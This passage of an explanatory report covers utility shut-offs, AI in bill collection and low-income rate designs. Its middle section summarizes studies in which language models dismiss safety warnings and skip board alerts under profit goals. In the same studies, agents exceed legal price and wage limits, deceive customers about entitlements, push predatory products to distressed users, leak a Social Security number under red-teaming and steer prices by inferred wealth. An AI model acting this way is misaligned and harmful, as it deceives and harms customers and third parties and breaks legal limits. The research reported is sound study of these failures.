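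With only 20 kilowatt-hours, the same method would fully supply the microwave and washing machine but run the refrigerator only about a third of the time, even if the household had ranked it first, because the refrigerator uses so much power that it provides less measured value per dollar. A minimum for the refrigerator would prevent this if there were enough credit to pay for it, but with no credit the program could not keep anything running.

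### Where newer AI might come in

A remote switch is simple automation that only carries out an instruction. A risk score is a statistical prediction from past records. Newer AI systems, such as language models, can also read a customer's message, discuss a payment plan and choose what to do next. Xcel's experience suggests that a cheaper way to disconnect people may be enough to raise shut-offs sharply, even without any of these abilities.

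It is unclear how widely utilities were using newer AI for collections in 2026. The Minnesota and Illinois cases are not evidence either way, because they concern remote switches and scores.

Newer AI could make it much cheaper to consider each customer's circumstances. The recorded Xcel call involved a mediator, an agent and a supervisor, and the customer still got no agreement. An AI system could respond to every payment offer, which would help customers if the utility let it accept what they could afford. But if the utility told it to collect as much as possible, it could use the same conversation to estimate the most that each household could be pressured into paying.

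## How language models behave when told to maximize profit or efficiency

A company can set a language model's objective in a sentence of ordinary English, usually in the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before any document or customer message. Unlike the revenue rule for shut-offs, the sentence contains no numbers, so the model has to work out what "maximize profitability" means in each case. Researchers can measure the sentence's effect by changing only that sentence.

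### A profit goal and three safety reports

*The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) gave eight models the role of financial assistant at a fictional maker of household cleaning products. Each model read one internal document and reported what it found, how serious it was and whether the board of directors needed to know. Company policies in the prompt called for alerting the board to safety trends that could foreshadow a serious incident.

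Each document combined a warning sign with an employee's reassurance. In one, safety incidents had risen from one to two to four over three quarters, but the safety coordinator noted that four was below the company's threshold for alerting the board. In another, near-accidents were several times as frequent on one shift as on the others, and a manager attributed this to that shift's good reporting habits. In the third, a bathroom cleaning product had a borderline eye-irritation score, and the company's regulatory manager favored the milder classification.

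One version of the prompt stated no objective. A second added a paragraph that made profitability the model's primary objective and warned against both escalating routine matters and missing serious ones. A third also listed the costs of each mistake. For each of the 8 models, So ran every combination of 3 documents and 3 prompts 50 times, for a total of 3,600 trials. Three language models, including one of the eight tested, then judged whether each response raised the concern or accepted the reassurance.

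With the profit paragraph, the share of responses that dismissed the risk rose by 6.8 percentage points, and the share that recommended alerting the board fell from 74.4% to 60.5%. Listing the consequences of both mistakes did not remove the effect. Dismissals were still 5.4 points higher than with no objective, and 66.0% of responses recommended an alert.

The fall in alerts seems more important than the rise in dismissals, because a director can't weigh a warning without receiving it. This weakens the argument, made by defenders of the efficiency measure, that someone else can consider what it leaves out.

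### Changing the wording

The profit paragraph also included language about how to handle warnings, which might have caused some of the shift. A further 3,240 trials on four models removed that language and changed only the objective.

| Objective in the prompt | Change in risk-dismissing responses, compared with no objective |
|---|---|
| Maximize efficiency | +9.7 points |
| Maximize growth | +9.7 |
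| Maximize profit | +8.3 |
| Sound business judgment | +7.2 |
| Stakeholder aligned | +6.4 |
| Profit plus safety | +6.4 |
| Reasonable diligence | +6.1 |
| Safety only | +0.6 |

The first seven results are too close together to rank, so they don't show that "efficiency" is a more dangerous word than "profit". The +6.4 and +6.1 results also fall just short of the usual standard for ruling out chance.

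Adding safety to the profit goal did not clearly help, and neither did a goal that referred to stakeholders. A goal can include several interests without specifying how much each one counts, which is one reason to consider hard limits instead of extra goals.

So argues that the direction of the objective causes the shift, since a goal about safety alone had almost no effect. But "reasonable diligence" is not obviously an instruction to seek more profit, and its estimated effect is close to that of the profit goal. The shift might instead occur because businesslike language makes a model treat a report as routine. In either case, a company could not count on milder wording to avoid the problem.

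### Which models changed, and what they wrote

The effect varied widely between models. The profit paragraph raised dismissals by 20.7 points for OpenAI's o4-mini, by more than 15 for xAI's Grok 3 Mini and by about 12 for DeepSeek-R1. It had almost no effect on Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash or a Qwen3 model. With only eight models, the average depends heavily on which ones were tested. Under one of So's stricter statistical checks, which accounts for this, the overall result falls slightly short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

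All eight models produced reasoning traces, the text a model generates before its answer. They mentioned the risk in more than 99% of traces, with or without a profit goal, so they had not simply missed it. The profit goal changed how they used financial arguments. Without it, they argued in 56.0% of traces that profitability favored raising the alarm, for example because a lawsuit would cost more than an investigation. With it, that share fell to 46.1%, while the share in which they used profit to dismiss the concern rose from 24.2% to 36.1%.

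A trace may not reveal what produced an answer, but the rise in dismissals was almost the same, at 6.7 points, when the judges could not see the traces. In a small follow-up, setting o4-mini to reason for longer reduced its shift from about 20 points to 3. That test had only ten trials for each combination, so the result is promising but tentative.

### From safety reports to unpaid bills

None of the three documents concerned a customer who could not pay, so applying these results to poor customers is an inference. In five other industries, So also found increases, averaging 12.0 points, although the increase in healthcare could easily be due to chance. But when a document described an obvious emergency, such as an immediate fire hazard, every model raised the alarm whatever its objective. The eight models were not the strongest available in late 2026, and newer ones could be more or less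 susceptible.

There is some reason to expect a larger effect on household C. A profit goal can still justify investigating a dangerous workplace, because injuries are expensive, but supplying power to someone who will never pay is harder to justify that way. But a model might treat cutting off a sick person's power in a heat wave as an obvious emergency. Its response would be less certain for an overdue account with a vague note about someone's health.

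To the objection that the models were only following instructions, So replies that companies would not want them to dismiss safety warnings. This reply is good for product hazards but weaker for unpaid bills, because a company may want to stop serving people who cost it money.

No published experiment appears to test directly whether a profit goal makes a language model less likely to help someone with no money. A researcher could give a model the same debt, illness and request for help, change only the customer's income and the company's objective, and compare how often the model offers a payment plan. Existing experiments cover parts of this question.

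### Agents in simulated economies

*When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) tested agents (models that act through software tools) in five simulated economic roles: managing investments, quoting share prices, advising clients, setting wages and running an online platform. Each of the 828 cases included a rule the agent could break, such as a price ceiling or a ban on using private data.

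In 258 cases, the agent had a performance goal and nobody asked it to break the rule. In the others, the user or another character pushed it to do so. Across eight models, the share of actions that broke a rule ranged from 8.5% for GLM-5 to 40.6% for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model. When the agent had only a performance goal, the range was 10.1% to 29.5%. These rates exclude cases in which the agent took no action.

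The platform cases are closest to the pricing problem. In one example, a typhoon warning increases demand, and the agent sets a delivery fee that is capped by law. When models in the price-gouging cases were given only a performance goal, GPT-5.4 exceeded the legal limit in 11% of its actions and DeepSeek-V3.2 in 81%. When the user asked for an illegal price, six of the eight models set one at least 93% of the time.

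Investment cases showed a different pattern. No model exceeded the limit on a risky holding when the user asked it to, but two did so more than 90% of the time when given only a performance goal. A company that tested its agent only with improper requests would have missed this behavior.

Ling and colleagues also ran agents for 30 rounds, making the target harder to meet after every ten. In the hiring version, the final target called for a monthly wage of 2,200 yuan, below the legal minimum of 2,320. Five of the eight models paid illegal wages, though none did so when the target stayed fixed. In the investment version, the average violation rate rose from zero to 87.5% in the second ten rounds, once no legal trade could meet the target.

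These targets eventually made it impossible to satisfy both the goal and the rule. The results show which one the models gave up, but not how often an ordinary sales target would cause harm. In the online platform version, the harder targets made no difference to seven of the eight models.

The violation rates also provide little evidence about lawful exclusion. A delivery fee just below the ceiling counts as compliant, even if a poor household can't afford it. The benchmark includes loan applicants from different cities, and most models given only a performance goal treated them equally. But the applicants had identical finances, so this result doesn't show how the models treat people who are less able to pay.

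### Debt collection and denied claims

Some research on automated debt collection treats leniency as a fault. *EmoDebt* (2025) cites an earlier finding that language models concede more than human negotiators do, to an excessive degree, and warns that an agent might "concede unfairly" to a debtor who sounds desperate. *Debt Collection Negotiations with Large Language Models* (2025) used synthetic debts in a simulation and calls for more validation before its method is used on real people. *Everyone is unique* (2026) trained an agent to pursue both long-term repayment and a good experience for the debtor. This objective gives the debtor some weight, but a pleasant conversation does little for someone who still loses power.

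*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested whether language models acting as customer-service agents would deny people what they were owed. The eight topics included debt collection, health insurance and security deposits. The researchers first checked that a model knew what the customer was entitled to. They then gave it a private business goal that favored a different outcome, but did not tell it to lie.

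Across 18 models, agents made false claims in about a quarter of the conversations. GPT-5.5 made none, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro made them in more than half. The simulated customers varied in how much they trusted the agent, but not in how much money they had. Trust barely affected how often agents made false claims, but among the 11 models that made them most often, the claims worked about 18% of the time with the least trusting customers and 58% with the most trusting.

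An AI agent that treats all insurance customers alike could still do more damage to those with less money. According to *BABA-Bench* (2026), American patients in households earning less than $50,000 are among the least likely to contest a denial of coverage. In a hypothetical case, an agent wrongly denies 10 of 100 claims from rich customers and 10 of 100 from poor ones. If half of the denied rich customers win an appeal but only one in five of the denied poor customers do, 5 rich customers and 8 poor ones lose what they were owed.

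A sales agent may also have a reason to seek out people in financial trouble. In *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o promoted a sponsor's predatory product to a user in financial distress in all 200 trials. Ten open-source models did so in 958 of 1,000. The two OpenAI models are old by late 2026 standards, so their exact rates may not apply to current models.

Utility customers could also suffer from an agent that has no harmful goal. *VAmoS Part Deux* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 voice systems on simulated calls to a utility's billing line. The policy in the prompt included income-based payment arrangements and protection from winter shut-offs. The systems completed 17.3% to 44.7% of calls correctly, though the researchers had deliberately picked difficult calls.

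The simulated caller thought 2,072 calls had succeeded, but 54.2% of them failed the researchers' check. A real customer could hang up believing that a payment plan was in place and later lose power. The test did not include a profit goal, so it measures competence and cannot show how a utility's financial aims would affect the results.

### Prices and guesses about wealth

In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) ran 325,000 trials in which 13 models recommended flights, health insurance or graduate programs to invented users. Eight of the models systematically recommended more expensive options to wealthier users for the same request, without being told to consider wealth. Some models could infer a user's wealth from unrelated emails, so they did not need the user's income on file.

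Compared with recommendations from an agent that knew nothing about the user, the flights recommended to wealthier users cost $85 more on average, and those recommended to poorer users cost $51 less. This gap is not necessarily harmful, since poorer users may want cheaper flights. But if a personal assistant can do this unprompted, a company's sales agent could presumably estimate ability to pay from similar clues. Withholding financial information removed most of the gap, but withholding other details sometimes increased it.

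Competition between agents will not necessarily keep prices low. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) found prices ranging from competitive to nearly monopolistic, depending on how sellers set up their agents. In the earlier example with ten buyers, the monopoly price excluded four people who would have bought at the competitive price.

Changing what agents earn may work better than warning them. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) found that a warning in the prompt lowered prices but left them above the competitive level. Reducing agents' payoffs by the damages they could expect to pay brought prices close to that level, and adding another seller lowered prices further.

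### Goals that count other people

Prompts can also make agents treat people better. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) had GPT-5.1 agents play sellers who know more than their customers, as mechanics and doctors often do. A customer has either a small or a big problem, and solving it is worth 10 points. A cheap treatment costs the seller 2 points and fixes only small problems, while an expensive one costs 6 and fixes both.

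Suppose a customer with a big problem pays 8 points. If the seller honestly provides the expensive treatment, each side gains 2. If the seller provides the cheap one, the seller gains 6 and the customer loses 8. Language-model sellers tried to cheat when they could, whether the prompt gave them a selfish objective or none. In single-round markets, cheating almost disappeared when the prompt gave sellers a dislike of inequality or a preference for efficiency.

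"Efficiency" here meant the total payoff to everyone, including customers, but in So's prompts, an assistant reporting to the company's management could easily take it to mean the company's own efficiency. The simulated market gave every customer the same 10 points for a solved problem, so maximizing the total did not favor the rich the way maximizing willingness to pay does.

*Grounded, Compute-Efficient LLM Policy Agents for Energy-Poverty Equity* (2026) used a model to set policy in a simulated market where households trade electricity. The model's purpose was to reduce energy poverty, and it cut the average energy burden, the share of income spent on energy, from 24.7% to 17.7%. These two experiments suggest that an agent can pursue other people's interests when its designers specify them clearly and it can observe the results, whereas a vague reference to stakeholders gives it no clear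 goal and no results to observe.

### People outside the conversation

Many agents have no clear record of whom their actions affect. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make six agents fail. The agents had email accounts, long-term memory and control of their own computers. One refused to reveal a Social Security number but disclosed it when a researcher asked for the whole email containing it.

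Shapira and colleagues attribute such failures partly to the lack of a "stakeholder model", a consistent account of whom an agent serves, whom it might affect and what it owes each of them. Without one, the agents tended to satisfy whoever spoke most urgently, recently or forcefully. The study collected examples of failures but did not estimate how often they occur. If an agent responds mainly to the people who contact it, those who never do are at a disadvantage, which could include a lodger whose landlord is arguing with the electricity company.

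Research on assistants has paid little attention to people other than the user. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of assistants built around one user that came to involve other people. It identified 118 instances of risk, including leaked private information and confusion over whose instructions to follow. Researchers had implemented or tested responses to only 32 of these.

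None of the review's five categories covers people who lose access to a service because they cannot afford it. The review looked for cases in which an assistant's work involves people other than its user, for example because they share an account or appear in someone's emails. An agent that sets a price too high for a household may never process any information about that household, so such a review could easily miss this kind of harm.

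With a good stakeholder model, an agent would know that household C exists, but its objective would also have to give C some weight. *ManagerBench* (2025) found that many models chose options that harmed people in order to meet operational goals, even though their assessments of the harm agreed with human judgments. The reasoning traces in So's study also mentioned risks that the models then dismissed.

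### What developers ask of their models

AI developers try to train models to give some weight to people whom a profit or efficiency objective leaves out. In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to care about the people its actions affect as well as those it talks to. Anthropic also tells Claude not to harm or deceive third parties on behalf of the people it works for, and generally to put ethics before helpfulness when the two conflict. A business can limit what Claude does for its customers, but Claude should still direct them to emergency help if a life is at risk and refuse to treat them in ways that break consumer-protection law.

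The constitution also asks Claude to follow reasonable business instructions without demanding an explanation, much as an employee would. It distinguishes causing harm from intervening to prevent harm that Claude hasn't been asked to address, and puts more limits on intervening.

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, around five values. Faithfulness to human intent is the foundation, and the others include care and minimizing harm. Under the spec, models should ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest sign of what people want, within firm boundaries set by OpenAI. These values give a model grounds to consider people other than those instructing it, but a company's lawful goal still carries considerable weight.

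Suppose a utility uses one of these models to answer calls. When household C calls, it is a user, and the model should be honest about any payment plan and suggest emergency help if a life is in danger. If the utility uses the same model to rank overdue accounts overnight, C is a third party who never speaks to it. The model might reasonably flag a note about medical equipment. But disconnecting C may be legal and involve no deception, and neither document contains a general rule that a company must serve people who can't pay.

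A model can be honest with customers and still treat them differently according to what they can pay. In the test of denied entitlements, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 almost never made false claims, even when their business goal favored doing so. But in the study by Priyanshu and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 showed the largest gap between recommendations to richer and poorer users.

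## Lifeline rates and bills tied to income

A customer who can afford the bill is unlikely to be disconnected, whatever the utility or its software maximizes. Regulators can therefore protect poor households by lowering their bills. But the utility still has to cover its costs, and the standard economic rule for doing so puts the highest markups on things people can't easily do without.

### Paying for the wires

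Power lines cost about the same to maintain whether customers use a lot of electricity or a little. A utility that charged only its marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more unit, would not earn enough to pay for them, so it has to add a markup. Markups cause some waste, because they put off customers who would have paid what the extra power costs to supply. In 1927 Frank Ramsey worked out how a government could raise a given sum in taxes with the least waste of this kind, and in 1956 Marcel Boiteux applied the idea to public utilities. If the price of one product doesn't affect demand for another, the rule is:

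(p − m) / p = k / |ε|

Here p is the price, m is the marginal cost, and ε is the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases change when the price rises by 1%. The number k is the same for every product and just large enough to cover the fixed costs. A high price changes behavior least for products that people will buy almost as much of anyway, which are often necessities, so the rule puts the largest markups on them.

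Feldstein (1972), in *La equidad distributiva y la estructura óptima de los precios públicos*, the Spanish edition of an article from the *American Economic Review*, considered this rule inadequate because it ignores who pays. His corrected version is:

(p − m) / p = (1 − R/λ) / |ε|

R is the average social value of an extra dollar to the product's buyers, weighted by how much each buys. It is higher for products that poor people buy more of. λ is the shadow price of the utility's budget, or how much social welfare falls when the utility has to raise one more dollar.

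Suppose a utility can charge separately for basic use and for extra use, such as heating a pool. Household A buys 8 units of basic use and 18 of extra use, and household B buys 2 units of basic use and 3 of extra use. A planner counts an extra dollar as worth 0.5 to A and 4 to B, so R is (8 × 0.5 + 2 × 4) / 10 = 1.2 for basic use and 1.0 for extra use.

| | Basic use | Extra use |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal cost | 10 cents | 10 cents |
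| Fall in purchases when the price rises 1% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Ramsey's price, with k = 0.1 | 20 cents | 12.5 cents |
| Feldstein's price, with λ = 1.25 | 12.5 cents | 16.7 cents |

Both pairs of prices raise about $1.50 toward the fixed costs, but Feldstein's correction makes basic use cheaper than extra use. This protection weakens as the utility needs more money. If λ rises to 1.3, the price of basic use rises 30%, to about 16 cents, while the price of extra use rises only 11%.

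The correction does nothing for household C. Because C buys no power, R stays at 1.2 however much the planner values C's dollar.

The correction changes relative prices only if rich and poor people buy products in different proportions. Most households buy the same electricity over the same wires, so regulators who want to help poor customers usually vary the price by how much a household uses or by its income.

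### One winter bill under different designs

A household with a monthly income of $1,500 might get a winter bill of $300, for 1,500 kilowatt-hours at 20 cents each, while still owing $1,200 from earlier bills.

A lifeline rate may charge every customer less for the first block of electricity and more for the rest. If the first 500 kilowatt-hours cost 12 cents each and the rest cost 24 cents each, this household pays $60 + $240 = $300, the same as before. Any customer, rich or poor, who uses only 500 kilowatt-hours pays $60 instead of $100.

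A flat discount gives every qualifying household the same percentage off. The most common discount is 20% to 25%, according to the Regulatory Assistance Project, a nonprofit that advises energy regulators. A 20% discount leaves a bill of $240, which is still 16% of this household's income. States can also give larger discounts to poorer households. The lowest income band gets 50% off in Connecticut and 86% off in New Hampshire, which would leave bills of $150 and $42, respectively.

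A percentage-of-income payment plan limits a household's bill to a share of its income, between 3% and 6% in most plans. At 6%, a household with an income of $1,500 pays no more than $90. Ohio's plan, described in the Office of the Ohio Consumers' Counsel's *Percentage of Income Payment Plan (PIPP Plus)*, charges 5% of income for electricity, or 10% in an all-electric home, with a minimum of $10 a month.

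Arrears forgiveness cancels old debt as the customer pays new bills, but it does not reduce those bills. In the example in National Grid's *Arrears Management Program (AMP)*, a Massachusetts customer who owes $1,200 has $100 forgiven with each on-time payment of $150.

The table compares this household with household C, assuming C has the same bill and debt but no income, and is in the lowest discount band.

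| Design | Household with $1,500 a month pays | Household C is asked to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap first block | $300 | $300 |
| Flat 20% discount | $240 | $240 |
| Tiered discount of 50% | $150 | $150 |
| Tiered discount of 86% | $42 | $42 |
| Cap at 6% of income | $90 | $0 |
| Ohio's plan, not all-electric | $75 | $10 |
| Arrears forgiveness alone | $300, with $100 of debt forgiven | $300, with nothing forgiven if it can't pay |

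Any discount short of 100% leaves C with a bill it cannot pay. Only a bill set as a share of income falls to zero when income does, and Ohio still requires a minimum payment of $10 a month. That is a small sum, but C would have to get it from somewhere every month.

Ohio's plan changes what C is worth to the utility. Under *Payment and crediting arrangements and responsibilities* in the Ohio Administrative Code, a fund pays the utility whatever remains of the bill after the customer's installment, but the utility cannot claim a missed installment from the fund. If C enrolls, the utility can collect $290 a month from the fund and risks losing only $10, so even a utility that cares only about revenue has a reason to keep C connected. The other designs provide such a reason only if someone also pays C's share.

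The reason lasts only while C stays in the plan. Customers must make up missed installments by the anniversary of their enrollment, and those who drop out generally have to pay what they missed before they can rejoin.

Income-based bills weaken the incentive to save energy. Under a 6% cap, the household in the example pays $90 whether it uses $300 or $400 worth of power, so it saves nothing by turning down the heat. Ohio requires customers in its plan to apply for any weatherization help they qualify for, which may limit wasted energy.

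Bills also jump at the income limit. A person living alone in Ohio qualifies with up to about $2,296 a month and would pay $115 at that limit. With slightly more income, the same person would owe the full $300. Ohio softens this jump by letting customers who leave the plan pay the average of their old installment and a regular budgeted bill for 14 months. If the budgeted bill were also $300, they would pay about $207 a month. Tiered discounts have smaller jumps between bands. Illinois offers monthly discounts to customers of its largest utilities whose incomes are up to 300% of the federal poverty level, according to the Illinois Commerce Commission's *Illinois winter disconnection rule in effect through March* (2025), while Ohio's plan stops at 175%.

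### Low use is a poor guide to low income

A large advantage of a cheap first block is that nobody has to apply for it. It would work well if poor households reliably used little electricity.

Borenstein (2010), in *The Redistributional Impact of Non-linear Electricity Pricing*, tested this with nearly all the 2006 residential bills from California's three big private utilities. After the state's electricity crisis of 2000–01, regulators had held down the price of the first two blocks of usage and raised the price of the rest. Southern California Edison charged 11.6 cents for each kilowatt-hour up to a baseline and 30.5 cents in the highest blocks. A studio apartment and a four-bedroom house in the same region had the same baseline.

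About a quarter of Edison's customers were on CARE, a separate discount for low-income households. CARE customers tended to use less power, and 45% of them stayed within the baseline, compared with 32% of other customers. But more than half still bought some power at higher prices. Because CARE customers were a minority, about two-thirds of the households that stayed within the baseline were not on the low-income rate. Some of these households were probably poor but had never signed up, so the share with comfortable incomes would be lower.

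Borenstein estimated that the block prices saved households with incomes under $20,000 about $5 a month, or 12% of their bills. Without CARE, the saving would have been $9 to $11. He had no record of each customer's income, so he matched bills to census data for small neighborhoods. This method is imprecise because rich and poor households often live on the same streets. About 18% of households had incomes below $20,000, but only 2.5% lived in a neighborhood where the median income was that low. His estimate of the cut in the poorest group's bills was 8% when he assumed that income and electricity use were unrelated within each neighborhood, and 29% when he assumed that the poorest households always used the least.

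He also found that the block prices wasted a lot compared with the money they moved, because some customers paid far more than the marginal cost and others paid less. CARE helped poor households with much less waste. In the block prices' favor, a much larger share of the money they moved came from the richest fifth of households. A regulator who cares mainly about taxing heavy users might still choose them, but they are a clumsy way to reach poor people.

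### Getting people enrolled

Income tests direct the money better but require customers to prove that they are poor. Applicants to Ohio's plan need photo identification, recent bills and proof of income for every adult in the household, and approval can take up to 12 weeks. They must also have an active account in their own name, so the program leaves out lodgers whose landlords pay the electricity bill, just as a measure of the utility's revenue does.

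In Massachusetts, 17,300 gas and electric accounts were in arrears forgiveness at the end of 2012, about 4% of the roughly 400,000 on discounted rates, though many discount customers had no large debt and so didn't qualify (Harak 2013, *Helping Low-Income Utility Customers Manage Overdue Bills through Arrearage Management Programs (AMP)*). Harak describes a disabled 71-year-old widow who overlooked her utility's letter about the program roughly a year before she spoke to him.

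Utilities can enroll people without an application. Berkshire Gas signed up every eligible customer automatically and let them opt out. Automatic enrollment reached more people, but fewer of them finished. Most utilities allowed only one attempt in a lifetime, so a customer enrolled at a bad moment could lose their only chance. National Grid now requires only that a customer has not been in the program within the last three months.

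The details of the reward seem to matter too. An early version of the Massachusetts program canceled no debt until a customer had made six payments in a row. Later versions reduced the debt with every payment, and customers kept those reductions even if they dropped out. Program staff thought that seeing the balance fall each month was a large part of why people kept paying.

### Whether forgiveness brings in more money

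Columbia Gas of Massachusetts compared low-income customers in its arrears forgiveness program with a random sample of those outside it over the year to October 2012. Customers in the program paid 67% of what the company billed them, and the others paid 44%. Because this compares two groups in the same year, it doesn't show that anyone's payments rose, though the Regulatory Assistance Project describes it as a rise of about 50% after enrollment.

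The groups probably differed from the start. Utilities encouraged customers to enroll only if they had some ability to pay their current bills, and people who ask to join a payment program are likely to be more determined to pay. Evidence from New York's On-Track program, an earlier version of the same idea, is better because it compares customers with their own past. Participants paid about 10% more during their year in the program than before it, and 5% more in the year after. But people tend to join when their finances are at their worst, so some of them would have recovered anyway.

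Forgiving debt also means giving up money the utilities might have collected. In 2012 Massachusetts customers in the program paid $17.8 million and had $15.9 million of debt forgiven. If they had paid at the lower Columbia Gas rate without the program, their payments would have been about $11.7 million. On that assumption, the program brought in an extra $6.1 million and paid for itself if the utilities could otherwise have collected no more than about 38% of the forgiven debt. That seems likely for people who were already far behind, and the utilities also saved on collections and shut-offs. But if half of the difference in payment rates came from who enrolled, the break-even figure would be about 19%, and it would be much less clear that the program paid for itself.

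An older comparison of states, *Alternatives to Utility Service Disconnection* (Burns, Beecher and colleagues, 1995), is less favorable. It found that bad debt tended to be lower where utilities tied bills to income and higher where they forgave arrears. This is weak evidence about cause, since a state with a lot of bad debt has more reason to try forgiveness. For electricity, only two of the states it surveyed had such a program.

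Harak works for the National Consumer Law Center, which campaigns for these programs, but he acknowledges their main limit, which is that someone who cannot afford the new bills will not earn any forgiveness. A Wisconsin utility surveyed 200 customers in Green Bay and found that 47% of those with payment problems were too poor to pay. Another 41%, the group forgiveness suits best, had the money but managed it badly, and only 12% could have paid on time.

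It therefore works better alongside a bill people can pay. In Ohio, each on-time installment also cancels one twenty-fourth of the old debt, so the household in the example would pay $75 a month and clear its $1,200 debt in two years. Massachusetts relied on percentage discounts, and the National Consumer Law Center's *Massachusetts Discount Rate Customers Falling Farther Behind on Utility Bills* reports that the arrears of the state's discount customers kept growing in the data to September 2024.

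### Who pays for the discount

Other customers usually pay for help with low-income customers' bills. Ohio adds a charge to retail customers' electricity bills, according to the LIHEAP Clearinghouse's *Overview of Low-Income Restructuring Legislation and Implementation* (2008). Massachusetts lets utilities recover the cost of arrears forgiveness through their rates. In California, other households paid part of the cost of the CARE discount in 2006 through a charge on each kilowatt-hour, but businesses and farms paid more than half.

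Suppose 100 households each have a $300 bill, and ten of them join a plan that caps their bills at $90. The other 90 must cover $2,100, or about $23 each. But without a plan, poor customers don't always pay in full. If those ten would have paid only $100 each, the others would eventually have covered $2,000 in bad debt anyway, so the plan adds just over $1 to each of their bills. The true cost lies somewhere between these figures and depends on how much the ten would have paid and whether the utility would have cut them off.

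The charge that funds the discount can be hard on households that just miss qualifying, which are only slightly better off than those it helps. Next 10's *Paying for Electricity in California* (2022) examined the costs that the state's utilities recover through rates on top of the marginal cost of power. Richer households paid more of these costs in dollars, but poorer households paid a larger share of their income, and the burden was more regressive than the state sales tax.

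### Cash or taxes instead

Many economists would rather give poor people money than a discount on electricity. A household with $210 in cash, instead of a $210 discount, could pay the utility, or the rent if that was more urgent, and it would still save money by using less power. A progressive income tax would also take more from the rich than a charge on each kilowatt-hour. Stiglitz's *In Praise of Frank Ramsey's Contribution to the Theory of Taxation* notes that allowing for such a tax changes Ramsey's results in important ways. If government could redistribute income well enough, it would have less reason to do so through prices.

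Feldstein replies that ideal redistribution is impossible in practice, so whoever sets public prices has to consider who pays them. A utility commission can approve a discount, but it cannot raise income taxes or mail checks. Energy costs also vary a lot between homes, and an income-based bill adjusts for this. A cash payment large enough for the average poor household may not cover the bill for a home with bad insulation and electric heat.

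The objection is stronger against how states fund discounts than against the discounts themselves. A legislature could keep the 6% cap and pay the remaining $210 from income taxes, which would protect the household without raising its neighbors' bills, but the legislature could later stop paying.

### Telephone and internet support

The Affordable Connectivity Program gave low-income households a monthly discount on internet access, and Congress paid for it from general government funds. When the money ran out in 2024, Congress did not replace it, and the discounts ended.

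Lifeline, an older federal program, survived. It gives qualifying low-income Americans discounts on phone and internet service. The Universal Service Fund pays for it by collecting a percentage of telecommunications companies' revenue from interstate and international calls. Lifeline's legal basis goes back to 1934, when, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. Consumers’ Research* (2025), Congress told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to make service available "so far as possible, to all the people of the United States", a goal that includes people whether or not they can pay.

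Lifeline takes a fixed dollar amount off the monthly price. For someone with no income, this can be better than a percentage discount because it makes a cheap enough plan free. *Lifeline Subscribers Rely on Benefit for Healthcare, Employment* (Keith, 2026) describes a survey by the National Lifeline Association (2026), an industry group, that received 83,370 responses. A large majority of the subscribers who responded said they rationed data and would lose service entirely without the program. The people who value the program most may have been the most likely to respond, and the association has an interest in the result.

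The fund's weakness is its narrow revenue base. The charge was 38.1% of call revenue in the last quarter of 2025. It reached 42% a year later (Neenan, 2026, *USF Contribution Factor to Hit 42 Percent in Q4*) and will rise to a record 48.3% in the first quarter of 2027 (Neenan, 2026, *USF Contribution Factor to Hit Record 48.3% in First Quarter of 2027*). Most companies pass it on, so a customer with $10 of long-distance charges could pay another $4.83. The charge also supports rural networks, schools and health care centers, so only part of it goes to poor households.

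Consumers' Research, a nonprofit advocacy group, challenged the arrangement in court. In June 2025 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that Congress had not unconstitutionally given away its power by letting the FCC set the charge (Gibson Dunn, *Supreme Court Rejects Nondelegation Challenge To The FCC’s Universal Service Fund*, 2025). Justice Neil Gorsuch, in dissent, called the power a "quintessential tax" and argued that Congress could not let the agency decide how much to collect (HWG, *Supreme Court Rules That Universal Service Fund Satisfies Non Delegation Test*, 2025).

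The group then won on a different argument. On October 15, 2026, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that the FCC had lacked authority to create the company that has run the fund since 1997, and struck down the charge for the last quarter of 2025. Lide and Stokes (2026), in *Fifth Circuit Rules the FCC Lacked Authority to Create USAC*, see no reason the same argument would fail against later charges, which Consumers' Research has also challenged. Companies still have to pay for now. Consumer groups were planning to contest the ruling in late November.

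Congress could settle the matter by authorizing the company or finding another source of money. Lawmakers had been working on changes to the fund for years, and in October 2026 they were still preparing a draft for discussion, according to Neenan (2026), in *USF Working Group ‘Getting Closer and Closer’ to Discussion Draft*.

The FCC has been checking more closely who receives Lifeline. In October 2026 it proposed more than $10 million in fines against two providers for allegedly defrauding the program, according to Law360's *FCC Proposes $10M In Fines For Alleged Lifeline Fraud*. Fraud wastes money that other customers have paid, so the scrutiny is reasonable. But if the FCC responds by asking subscribers for more proof of eligibility, some people who qualify will probably lose their discount because they can't produce the documents in time.

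## Equity weights: counting a poor person's dollar for more

Discounts and income-based bills lower what poor households pay, but an operator that maximizes willingness to pay will still rank households by how much they offer to pay. An equity weight changes that ranking by multiplying each person's gains and losses by a number that rises as income falls, so a dollar from household B counts for more than a dollar from household A.

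### Where the weight comes from

An extra $100 usually makes more difference to someone living on $15,000 a year than to someone living on $120,000. Economists call this diminishing marginal utility of income. Marginal utility is the welfare a person gains from one more dollar, and the standard formula assumes that it falls by about ε percent whenever income rises by 1%. For someone with income y, marginal utility is then proportional to y^(−ε). Dividing by the marginal utility of someone on the median income gives the weight:

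w = (y / median income)^(−ε)

Someone on the median income has a weight of 1. Someone on half the median has a weight of 2 if ε is 1, and about 2.6 if ε is 1.4. If ε is 0, everyone has a weight of 1. The formula assumes that everyone with the same income gets the same welfare from a dollar, so a household with a ventilator to run has the same weight as an equally poor household without one.

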